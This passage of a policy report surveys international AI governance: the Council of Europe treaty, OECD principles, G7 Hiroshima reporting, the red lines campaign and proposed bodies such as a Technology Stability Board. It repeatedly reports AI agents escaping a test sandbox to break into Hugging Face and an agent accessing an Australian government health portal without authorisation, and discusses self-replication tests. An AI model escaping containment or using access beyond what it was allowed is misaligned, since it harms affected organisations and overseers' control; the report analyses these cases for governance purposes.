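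The result is a compromise in Article 3 of the treaty. Article 3(1)(a) requires each state to apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Article 3(1)(b) covers all other companies and requires each state to "address risks and impacts" from their AI activities in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. Each state must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's main obligations to these companies or by taking "other appropriate measures".

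Those other measures can be weak. The treaty's explanatory report, which is a guide to the text but not an authoritative interpretation, says that a state may use voluntary measures and does not necessarily need new legislation. It also says the drafters expect states that choose this route to develop their approach over time. But the treaty sets no deadline, and a state can change its declaration at any time, in either direction.

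The groups therefore avoided the worst outcome, a treaty with no duties concerning ordinary companies, but did not get equal treatment of public and private actors. The Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, shared their complaint. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Assembly welcomed the text but regretted that it did not cover the two "to an equal extent". The EU also opposed the American proposal, so this partial success can't be credited to the groups' letters alone.

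The United States, where most leading developers are based, signed the treaty in September 2024 but had not ratified it by late October 2026. Supporters of the compromise could say that a looser treaty that includes the United States is worth more than a strict one without it, but the United States is not yet bound by the treaty.

### National security and defence

The open letter also asked the negotiators to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. The groups could not count on the EU's support on security, because the AI Act has a similar exemption.

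Under Article 3(2), a state need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests. The exemption covers companies as well as government agencies, so a developer that adapts a model for an intelligence service could fall under it. Such activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions, but this condition adds little because international law already bound states. The explanatory report limits the exemption more usefully by keeping ordinary police work under the treaty unless national security is at stake. It also keeps civilian uses of a system under the treaty when the system has security uses too.

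The treaty does not cover national defence. The groups had little chance of changing this, because the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes defence from the organisation's work and the zero draft already left it out. In November 2026 the organisation's human rights commissioner, Michael O'Flaherty, called for a separate binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Digi24's *Consiliul Europei cere „dezarmarea” inteligenței artificiale*.

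### What states must do

Article 16, the part of the treaty closest to AI safety rules, requires each state to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must take account of how likely and severe the harm is, and continue throughout a system's life. They must include monitoring and documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use and after major changes. Where appropriate, they should also consider the views of people whose rights are at stake.

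Governments have a lot of freedom in how they meet this duty. One state might require every developer of a powerful system to carry out an assessment, while another might sort systems into risk categories itself and ask for detailed assessments in only a few of them. In January 2023 the committee decided to put the detailed assessment method, which researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute were helping to develop, into a separate, legally non-binding document.

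The Conference of the Parties will follow up on how the treaty is carried out, using reports that each party must send it. It can interpret the treaty, recommend improvements and help settle disputes. But its recommendations are not binding, and it cannot inspect companies or hear complaints from individuals.

The Conference of the Parties can hold public hearings, but the treaty does not guarantee civil society a seat. The parties must agree on the Conference's rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Those rules could reopen the argument about who may attend, and a single government could block observers by maintaining its objection.

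The table compares the July 2023 demands with the final text.

| What the groups asked for | What the treaty has |
|---|---|
| Equal cover for public and private bodies, with no exemption for security or defence | A looser duty for companies, an optional exemption for security, and no cover for defence |
| Rights stated as rights, not principles | Equality and privacy listed as principles; existing human rights unaffected |
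| International human rights law above national law | Many duties that depend on each state's legal system, but no reduction of existing international obligations |
| Compulsory impact assessments for public and high-risk systems | A duty on states to have risk assessment measures, in a form they choose |
| A public register of those systems | None |
| Clear criteria for banning unacceptable systems | No common criteria; each state assesses whether it needs a ban |
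| Effective remedies | Remedies for human rights violations, with a way to complain |
| Independent oversight in each country and at the Council of Europe | Independent national oversight, but only a conference of governments above it |

The groups did best on remedies. European human rights law already required states to provide effective remedies, but Article 14 adds that when an AI system could significantly affect human rights, people must be able to get enough information to contest a decision that it made or substantially influenced.

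Civil society lost two provisions that the chair had drawn from the preparatory committee's recommendations and included in the zero draft. The treaty omits the draft's definitions of practices that states might prohibit. It also omits the right to human review, although the explanatory report gives such review as an example of a safeguard. In January 2023, observers had asked the negotiators to treat the committee's recommendations as a baseline and to strengthen them (*Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI*, 2023).

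CAIDP accepted the outcome, though it had been among the sharpest critics of the closed drafting. In CAIDP's statement on the final draft, Caunes said the security and defence exemptions were a concern, but called the treaty a milestone and hoped for a comprehensive system of international monitoring.

### One developer in two countries

Norway and Ukraine have both signed the treaty but made different choices about how to cover companies. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway declared that it will apply the main obligations to companies, while Ukraine declared that it will take other appropriate measures.

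Suppose both countries have ratified the treaty and it is in force. A frontier developer sells the same chatbot in each, and private recruitment agencies use it to shortlist job applicants. The model has a hidden tendency to mark down women who have taken parental leave.

Norway must have measures that address this risk of discrimination, including documentation and, where appropriate, testing. If an agency rejects a woman, she must be able to complain to a competent authority and get enough information to challenge the decision. An independent body must oversee compliance. The treaty does not bind the developer directly, so these duties would apply to the developer through Norwegian law, which may already contain some of them.

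Ukraine could pass an equally strict law, but it could also publish guidance or invite developers to sign a voluntary code. If it chose a code, the rejected applicant would keep whatever rights Ukrainian law on discrimination and data protection already gave her, but might gain nothing from the treaty. Ukraine would still have to report to the Conference on what it had done.

The difference disappears if a Ukrainian ministry hires the developer to shortlist candidates for government jobs. The developer is then acting on behalf of a public authority, so the whole treaty applies under Article 3(1)(a), as it does in Norway.

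### The EU's ratification and the missing signatures

The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty's main obligations to companies through the AI Act, and through other EU laws where relevant. This is the stricter of the two routes, but it gives developers such as OpenAI and Mistral no duties beyond those they already had under the Act, and the AI Office supervises them as before.

Ratification could matter more if the EU later wanted to weaken the Act. Once the treaty is in force, the EU will have promised other parties that its law on companies meets the treaty's obligations. But those parties could do little about a breach except raise it in the Conference or negotiate. The EU could also amend its declaration.

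The treaty is not yet in force, although many web pages describe it as if it were. The EU's ratification of 15 May 2026 was the only one in the Dutch database on 23 October, and there were no reports of another by early December. The treaty needs at least four more ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states.

No EU country has signed in its own name. MLex's *EU's signature of world's first AI treaty faces delay amid deadlock* reported that the Commission and EU governments had clashed over who had the power to sign. The three ratifications will therefore probably have to come from the 19 members outside the EU, 15 of which have signed. North Macedonia, which signed in May 2026, still had to analyse what ratification would require and adapt its laws, according to Meta.mk. Its justice minister particularly welcomed the treaty's flexibility.

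Even if all the missing ratifications had arrived on 15 December 2026, the treaty would not take effect until 1 April 2027, and governments' first reports would be due within two years, by April 2029. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment do not apply until December 2027, so the EU would have to rely on its other laws for the treaty's first eight months.

### Loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons

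The treaty does not mention any of these three risks. It has no category for frontier or general-purpose models, no threshold for computing power and no duty on developers to report serious incidents. But it covers the whole lifecycle of an AI system, which the explanatory report says includes building a model and adapting an existing one, so a frontier developer's work can fall within it.

A government could use Article 16 to act on extreme risks if it treated them as threats to human rights. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon would endanger the right to life. But Article 16 requires states to consider a system's context and intended use, and general-purpose models aren't intended for making weapons, so an assessment could miss that risk. The EU's original proposal for the AI Act had a similar weakness, which is why general-purpose models needed a separate chapter.

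Under Article 12, states are to promote reliable AI through measures that "could include" security requirements. The explanatory report adds that developers should make systems "secure and safe by design". Both passages are about protecting AI systems, and do not deal directly with AI models used in cyberattacks.

One sentence in the treaty's explanatory report comes closest to a rule on loss of control. Under that sentence, human oversight should, where appropriate, guarantee that an AI system has built-in limits it cannot override and that it responds to its operator. This covers systems that make or substantially inform decisions affecting human rights. The drafters were thinking of decisions about individuals, and they set no test that developers must pass.

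Article 3(3) exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty would therefore arguably cover a test like the one in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, if the break-in exposed people's private data. Under Article 25, the parties must also share information, as appropriate, about significant risks that arise in research or in the private sector, which could help governments warn one another after an accident.

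The parties could add rules on frontier AI later, since the preamble says further instruments may supplement the treaty. Changing the treaty itself would be harder, because an amendment takes effect only after every party accepts it.

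## What have the OECD and the G7 achieved with voluntary commitments?

The OECD and the G7 have given governments a common vocabulary for AI and persuaded several leading developers to describe their safety work in public. The AI Act and the Framework Convention now use the OECD's definition of an AI system almost word for word. In its code of conduct, the G7 asks developers to test their models for risks such as helping people develop biological weapons, and since 2025 the OECD has published companies' reports on how they follow the code. But nobody checks whether the reports are accurate, and neither the OECD nor outside researchers have shown that the reports have made any frontier model safer.

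### The OECD's principles

The AI Principles began with a group of more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, who met between September 2018 and February 2019. Governments then turned the group's advice into a recommendation, which the OECD's council adopted in May 2019. The recommendation has five principles for everyone who develops or uses AI, on subjects such as fairness, transparency, safety and accountability, and five recommendations for governments. A month later the G20, which includes China, adopted principles drawn from the OECD's.

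The OECD revised its AI principles in May 2024, partly to take account of generative AI. The most relevant addition for frontier models is that people should be able to override, repair or safely take out of service a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The principles don't say how a developer would show that this is possible.

Civil society formally takes part in this work through the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC), set up after OECD ministers met in Seoul in 2008. Its representatives can attend meetings of the OECD's digital policy committee and comment on drafts, but only governments make decisions. They have more regular access than observers had to the Council of Europe's drafting group.

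Marc Rotenberg, who later criticised that closed drafting for CAIDP, was one of the experts who prepared the 2019 principles. In 2018 he had helped write the Universal Guidelines for AI, a civil society text that would require organisations to shut down any system that people could no longer control. The OECD's 2024 addition is similar but weaker. By 2024, however, many governments and researchers were worried about losing control of AI, so the similarity alone does not show that civil society caused the change.

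### One definition in three texts

The OECD influenced binding law most clearly through its definition of an AI system. The 2019 version described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for a set of "human-defined objectives". The OECD's experts had based their account on a standard textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

Language models fitted the OECD's earlier definition of an AI system badly. They produce text and images, which are not obviously predictions or decisions, and they can pick up goals from their training data that nobody wrote down. The OECD's council therefore adopted a new definition on 8 November 2023. It added "content" to the list of outputs, allowed for implicit objectives, and made inference the central test by specifying that an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".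 A model that has learned from past cases infers in this sense, but a payroll program that applies a tax formula written by its programmers does not.

EU negotiators reached their deal on the AI Act a month later. Article 3 of the Act and Article 2 of the Framework Convention both use the same phrase about inference. The convention's explanatory report credits the OECD's revised definition directly, and recital 12 of the AI Act says the Act's definition should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations. The main difference is that the Act mentions autonomy in the definition's main sentence, while the other two texts mention it in a second sentence.

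The Commission may also have influenced the OECD. Its proposal of April 2021 listed "content" among the outputs of AI systems more than two years before the OECD did.

With a shared definition, a company does not have to work out separately under each text whether its product counts as AI. The definition does not single out the most dangerous systems, because a frontier model and a film recommender both meet it. The AI Act therefore relies on its compute threshold to identify them.

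### Expert groups, thresholds and a merger

The OECD now relies on standing groups of outside experts, whose work reaches governments through a working party of national officials. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), according to its acknowledgements, is based on work by an expert group on incidents, and the OECD prepared it under the working party's authority. The paper distinguishes incidents, in which an AI system has led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face was an incident, but the flaw in the company's sandbox would have been a hazard if OpenAI had found it before any agent used it. The OECD has since published a common format for reporting incidents, which countries can adapt to their own laws.

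Another group, on AI futures, whose co-chairs included Stuart Russell, published a list of priorities for governments in November 2024. They included clearer liability rules, "red lines" for some uses of AI, and steps to reduce the pressure on developers to race one another. These priorities went well beyond the 2019 principles, but they were the experts' suggestions and did not commit the member governments.

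In summer 2024 the OECD also held a public consultation, open to think tanks and companies, on when an advanced model becomes too risky. It asked whether thresholds based on computing power were appropriate, what other kinds might work, and what should happen to a system that exceeded one. In February 2025 the OECD issued a questionnaire asking developers how they classify "unreasonable risks", but it did not set a threshold of its own. The EU's Code of Practice does not set one either, although providers must justify their own risk tiers to the AI Office.

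In July 2024 the OECD merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI, which a group of countries led by France and Canada had founded in 2020. The combined body keeps the partnership's name and includes countries outside the OECD, such as India. The OECD says the body plans to widen participation in the G7's reporting framework.

### The G7's code of conduct

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima process in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. The code of conduct followed on 30 October. It applies to organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems", and the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* presents it as guidance to follow while governments work on more lasting rules. It asks developers to take 11 actions:

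1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life.
2. Look for weaknesses and misuse after release.
3. Publish what each system can do, where it fails and how people should use it.
4. Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments and researchers.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for managing risk.
6. Protect models against theft, including by insiders.
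7. Help people to recognise AI-generated content.
8. Invest in research on safety.
9. Give priority to systems that address problems such as climate change and disease.
10. Help to develop international technical standards.
11. Protect personal data and intellectual property.

The first action matters most for frontier AI. It calls for both internal and independent testing, in secure environments and at several points before release. The risks it lists include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It is broader than the EU's later Code in that it also lists harmful bias and discrimination, which are not on the Code's compulsory list. But developers need only pay attention to these risks "as appropriate", so a company that ignores one of them has not clearly departed from the G7 code.

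The G7 also promised to develop tools for monitoring how organisations applied the code. In the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, under Italy's presidency, it committed to doing this with the OECD's help. A task force of 17 organisations advised on the design, and a pilot that summer gathered answers from 20 organisations in ten countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*. The OECD opened the reporting framework on 7 February 2025.

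### From questionnaire to published report

An organisation can report if it is based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or another country that has adopted the OECD's AI Principles. It doesn't have to develop any AI models, so consultancies, schools and companies that use other developers' AI can also take part.

The organisation answers a questionnaire. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* set out the first version, which had 39 questions in seven sections covering the code's 11 actions. One question was about how the organisation tests whether a model is fit to move beyond development, and another was about whether and how it tests in secure environments. Most answers were free text, with no set length.

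The organisation must then attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, they do not assess whether the answers are true or whether the practices are good. Staff can ask for supporting information that stays confidential.

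The OECD publishes the full report on its website under the organisation's name. It also lists the organisation under the "HAIP Brand" (Hiroshima AI Process). The OECD says this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. Organisations must report again at least once a year to stay listed.

The OECD's only sanction is to remove an organisation that stops reporting, gives inaccurate information or acts contrary to its report. The sanction would be hard to use for inaccuracy, because OECD staff don't check the answers and would have to hear about errors from someone else, such as a journalist or a regulator.

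### What the first reports contained

The OECD published 25 reports in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part. *How are AI developers managing risks?*, the OECD's analysis of the reports, covers only the first 20, although some OECD web pages say it is based on all 25. The other five arrived between October and December, after the analysis was published.

In *G7 AI transparency reporting*, the OECD found that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology companies tended to have more advanced evaluation methods. Most organisations told people when they were dealing with AI, but few had widely adopted technical markers such as watermarks. The organisations worked with governments and universities more than with civil society.

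These findings describe what organisations said about themselves. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) read 24 of the reports and surveyed and interviewed people who work on AI. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, one focused on particular models, and ten mixed the two. A reader comparing two developers' safeguards would often have been comparing one company's general policy with another's safeguards for a particular model.

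Many organisations did not separate what they already did from what they planned. They described adversarial testing but rarely gave error rates or test scores that would show whether it worked. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which covered whether an organisation did something but not how. They also noticed that some of the companies under the closest public scrutiny, which had the staff to answer in detail, gave less specific answers than smaller companies.

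Most answers in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) are a sentence referring the reader to a named part of the company's website. The information there may be good, but Anthropic can change those pages at any time, so the report is a poor record of what the company was doing in April 2025.

The study also found that filling in the form helped some organisations find gaps in their procedures, or get technical, legal and management staff to agree on who was responsible for what. This probably helped organisations with less developed procedures most, since companies that already had large safety teams and published safety policies had less to discover.

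Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force submitted a report themselves. The study's criticism of the large companies is somewhat more credible because Brookings receives general donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one author had joined Amazon's cloud business by the time the study came out.

### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a simpler version of the framework on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. Model developers, companies that build applications and companies that only use AI now get different questions. Several questions combine tick-boxes with free text, so a reader can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each describes it. Bogen and colleagues had recommended both changes in January. The new version also adds questions about AI agents.

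More than 50 organisations pledged to use the new version, according to the OECD (2026). By late November the OECD had published 35 reports, but only about 20 came from organisations named in the pledge. Mistral and Amazon had both promised a report, but neither was among the 35. Meta and xAI had neither pledged nor reported.

Ten of the 35 reports came from French organisations, compared with none in 2025, so France's presidency of the G7 evidently helped with recruitment. Eight came from Japan and seven from the United States. The participants included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the Canadian company Cohere, as well as the operator of the Paris metro and a preparatory school in South Korea. The OECD wanted small organisations to join, and their reports may help others like them, but those reports contain little about frontier AI. One report from Meta would add more on that subject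 than ten from companies that use somebody else's model.

The OECD has begun to analyse the 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September. Its *Governing agentic AI* reported on 1 December that 26 of the organisations build or use AI agents, and that 20 of those 26 described specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight said they looked beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. This wider assessment would have been the most likely to catch the problem at OpenAI in July, which lay in the software around the models. A fuller analysis will cover reports that arrive by 15 January 2027.

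### Biological weapons in a Hiroshima report and under the EU's Code

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is among the more informative reports from a frontier developer. In its answers on identifying risk, the company says it tests before release whether its models could help with chemical and biological attacks. Under its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model rated "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them before OpenAI develops it further.

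The company also names outside organisations that have tested its models, including the British and American government institutes, and says more than 100 external testers worked on GPT-4o. It links to documents with further results. But in the answers themselves, it does not say what a model must be able to do in biology to count as "High", which rating any model received, or how well the safeguards worked.

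Under the EU's Code of Practice, OpenAI must go through the risk model by model.

| | OpenAI's Hiroshima report (2025) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the risk | Names help with chemical and biological attacks as a concern | Written scenarios, with an estimate of how likely and how severe each one is |
| Deciding how much is too much | Two levels from the company's own policy, with no biological test given for either | Measurable tiers set in advance, with a safety margin |
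| Outside testing | Examples the company chose | Required for each model, with two exceptions |
| Explaining a release | General description of the process | Reasons why the risk of this model is acceptable |
| Who receives it | Anyone | The AI Office |
| If the account is false | The OECD can remove the company from its list | The Commission can demand documents, test the model and impose a fine |

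The EU's version requires more in every row of the table except the one on who receives the report. A biosecurity researcher in Nairobi or Tokyo can read the Hiroshima report, but has no right to see the full model report that OpenAI sends to Brussels. The table also compares two different formats, because OpenAI wrote its Hiroshima report before the Code existed and publishes more about individual models elsewhere.

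A company preparing for one system can reuse some of its work in the other. Researchers at CeSIA, the French safety institute, compared the questions in version 2.0 with the AI Act and the Code. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, they report that 80% of the questions touch on EU requirements and that 58% of those align strongly or partly. That makes:

0.80 × 0.58 ≈ 0.46

Fewer than half of all the questions therefore match an EU requirement even partly. Those that do may still allow a much less detailed answer than the AI Office would accept.

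### Think7 and the G7 summits

Think7 is the G7's engagement group for think tanks. An institute from the country holding the G7 presidency usually organises it, as Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation did in 2025. Researchers from the member countries write policy briefs and agree on a joint statement before the summit.

G7 decisions on AI are difficult to trace to Think7. Its statement reaches governments alongside those of business, trade unions and other groups, often after officials have been negotiating for months, and the leaders do not explain which proposals they used. The work of think tanks and civil society organisations through the OECD left more evidence. CeSIA's comparison appeared on the OECD's website, and in October 2025 CAIDP joined an official group of partners that supports the Hiroshima process (CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*). Neither shows that these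 organisations changed the code's provisions for frontier developers.

The G7 had moved on to other priorities by then. At their Kananaskis summit in June 2025, the leaders issued a statement on AI for prosperity, which mainly covered helping small companies and public services adopt AI, and AI's energy needs. It added no commitments on dangerous capabilities. The relaunch of the reporting framework in 2026, under France's presidency, also put the emphasis on small and medium-sized companies. The 2023 text therefore remains the G7's most detailed statement of what frontier developers should do, although 2026 models can carry out long tasks on their own and break into well-defended networks.

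### Is voluntary reporting worth having?

The best argument for the Hiroshima process is its membership. The United States and Japan helped to write the code, and American and Japanese companies report under it. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, saw the G7's agreement as a promising sign that democracies could align their approaches. A wider Friends Group has grown to 57 countries, although organisations in 13 of them were not eligible to report in the first round.

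Supporters also say that governments need common questions before they can set common standards. Governments can't agree on how much outside testing is enough, for example, until they know what developers do now and use the same words for it. The OECD's definition of an AI system is a precedent, since it started in a non-binding recommendation and ended up in EU law. But that took more than four years and concerned one sentence that placed almost no burden on companies. A shared limit on biological capabilities, by contrast, could force a developer to hold back a product.

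Participants in the first round strongly opposed any ranking of the reports. They argued that it would penalise honesty and discourage organisations from taking part, because one that admitted a weakness would score worse than one that hid it. The objection is fair as long as nobody verifies the answers. But without a ranking, the case for reporting as an incentive is weaker, since a company gains little from having better safeguards if customers can't tell that they are better.

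Another problem with the framework is that companies choose whether to report, which practices to describe and which risks to take seriously. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) notes that Anthropic had left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it considered the capability insufficiently understood. That may be a reasonable scientific judgment, and the company can simply repeat it in a Hiroshima report. The EU's Code, by contrast, requires an assessment of harmful manipulation.

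Readers can infer little from these reports, as the events of 2026 showed. In its 2025 report, OpenAI said that its test environments met high security standards, with restricted access and monitoring. Fifteen months later its agents broke out of one. The statement may have been accurate at the time, and no questionnaire would have found a previously unknown software flaw. But the OECD had no means of testing the claim before the escape and no duty to investigate afterwards. It published OpenAI's next report on 2 October 2026, again without reviewing the content.

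Bogen and colleagues suggest that each organisation state which parts of its report an independent auditor has checked, when, and with what result. The OECD could make this modest improvement without new powers, and it would let readers separate tested claims from the rest. It would not help with companies that do not take part. The next section discusses proposals for a stronger international body, such as a Technology Stability Board, that respond to this weakness.

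Incident reporting has been the hardest test of the voluntary approach so far. Since 2023 the G7 has asked developers, through its code, to share information about incidents with public authorities "as appropriate". In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI identified the breach in August, during a review that followed the Hugging Face intrusion, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox (The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*).

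Even if OpenAI found the breach on the last day of August, it took ten days to report it. The EU's Code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, although that report would go to the AI Office, and the Australian case might not have qualified as serious. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, accepted that the company should have been much faster, but he did not commit it to a deadline and said that governments should set one.

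## Is a new international body for frontier AI needed?

Some of the work on frontier AI needs an international body, but by early December 2026 governments had not created one. No international forum can test a frontier model, check its developer's claims, or act on a cross-border incident. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board, and 20 countries have asked UN members to explore a new institution. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, rejects global governance of AI. Other countries could share incident reports and agree on common tests without American consent, but they could not inspect American companies.

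### Where the existing forums stop

Suppose an American developer's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a hospital network in Kenya. The Kenyan government would want to know which model was responsible, whether the agents were still active, and whether the company's account was true.

The OECD's incident format and the G7's code are voluntary, and the Council of Europe's treaty is not in force. The EU's AI Office could act only in cases linked to the EU market.

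Australia was in a similar position in 2026 after an OpenAI agent got into a government health database. Its prime minister disclosed the breach on 23 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, had told G20 finance ministers in August that many governments lacked protocols for managing the development and release of advanced models (Erkul Dayanc (2026), *Bank of England governor warns advanced AI could pose risks*).

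### The red lines campaign

On 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, CeSIA, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on "red lines", which they define as bans on uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. They wanted robust ways of enforcing these bans, and an independent body to oversee any later treaty.

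More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines at its launch, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers (Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025)). The totals have since passed 300 people and 90 organisations. Signatories who have had a role in the EU's rules include Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nicolas Moës, who now lead the Scientific Panel that advises the AI Office, and three chairs or vice-chairs of the Code of Practice (Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*).

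Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed as individuals, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta did not.

The campaign distinguishes two kinds of red line. Lines on uses limit what people may do with AI, such as letting it decide on a nuclear launch or using it for social scoring. Lines on behaviours limit what a system may be able to do, whoever runs it, such as copying itself without human permission or helping someone develop weapons of mass destruction. A government can comply with many lines on uses by controlling its own army and police, but compliance with lines on behaviours depends on developers testing their models.

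The campaign endorses no specific line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats, whose wording would matter a great deal. One of the examples would ban the "uncontrolled release" of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. That could miss a case like the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never released the agents involved, which escaped from a test. A ban on developing such agents without adequate containment would cover it.

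Governments will not meet the end-of-2026 deadline, which is less than a month away. The organisers had suggested that either the UN General Assembly could pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states could issue a ministerial statement launching them. The 20-country statement of September 2026 comes closest, but it does not name any prohibition or start negotiations. The best-known limit agreed by the two leading AI powers, that humans and not AI should control nuclear weapons, dates from 2024, before the campaign began.

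The organisers held six workshops in five countries and had contact with diplomats from more than 20. They say the same six subjects came up independently each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is encouraging, but people who attend a workshop on red lines are more likely than most to support red lines.

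### Turning a prohibition into a test

Governments may agree that AI should not copy itself and still disagree about when a model can do so. The Future Society took up this problem at its seventh Athens Roundtable, held in London in December 2025, where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines behind closed doors. According to The Future Society's summary, they wanted enforceable technical thresholds, ways to verify compliance, and standards shared by many countries and based on existing international law. Participants in another session called for standardised incident reports and secure ways of sharing the data.

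Self-replication shows how much a threshold has to specify. Negotiators would need to decide which tools the model gets, how many attempts it has, and how many successes count as crossing the line. Suppose testers run a model 100 times in a sealed network and it never copies itself to a second machine. Its true success rate could still be well above zero. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit, at 95% confidence, at three divided by the number of runs:

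3 ÷ 100 = 3%

If the developer ran 700 agents, roughly the number in the Hugging Face intrusion, a 3% rate would mean about 21 successes. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the testers would need around 3,000 runs with no successes. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as it would outside it.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

In mid-September 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, suggested an arrangement less formal than a treaty. He told Bloomberg that a "technology stability board" like the Financial Stability Board (FSB) would make sense, as CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports. Carney became the FSB's chair in November 2011 and later began a second three-year term (WatersTechnology's *Carney Reappointed FSB Chairman*).

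The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, after the financial crisis. Its members include finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the main economies, including the United States and China. No treaty gives it power over them. Members agree on a policy, put it into national rules and review one another's progress. A country that falls behind has to explain itself to the others, and banks and investors can read the reviews.

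The FSB's 2026 guidance on how financial firms should adopt AI is an example of this routine. An official from Singapore's monetary authority led the working group, with support from the FSB's secretariat and officials from the US Treasury, Federal Reserve and Securities and Exchange Commission. The group published a draft for comment, and in July the Federal Reserve (2026) said the final version would be ready later in the year for the G20, which the United States was chairing. The FSB (2026) "strongly encourages" firms to consult the guidance, but says the guidance is not meant to set an international standard and was not written to address the recent risks from frontier models.

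American officials thus helped write international guidance on AI in the same year their president rejected global control of it. Washington may find this format easier to accept than a treaty. Still, advice to banks on using AI is much less sensitive than limits on the models themselves.

An AI board could start as quickly as the Financial Stability Board did and copy its working groups and peer reviews. It could agree on what counts as a serious incident, compare national rules and warn governments about new dangers.

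Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the board would evaluate models before release (The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026)). The FSB has no equivalent task, because national supervisors inspect the banks. An AI board that tested models would need specialist staff, computing power and secure access to companies' most valuable files. If it left the testing to national authorities, most of its members would have nobody to do it.

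In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former OECD chief of staff similarly argues that the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision, works because its members do roughly the same job at home. Few countries have an AI ministry, and those ministries cannot investigate or punish companies. The EU's AI Office can do both, but it would have few counterparts in a new international body.

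The board was still a proposal in December. In September Solomon had discussed it with G7 and G20 colleagues, but when reporters asked whether Canada was leading the effort, he pointed to domestic legislation (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). In November Carney was still arguing for global AI governance in general, according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026). On 3 December Solomon said it had become more urgent to set something up "very quickly", but would not say whether the board was confirmed (Global News, 2026). Three European think tanks have asked EU leaders to support the board.

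### Twenty countries and an American refusal

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway started a broader initiative. Stubb's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. Leaders from 20 countries signed it, as did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission.

The text contains three requests. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including compulsory testing before release and access for independent evaluators. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to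 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation (Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026)).

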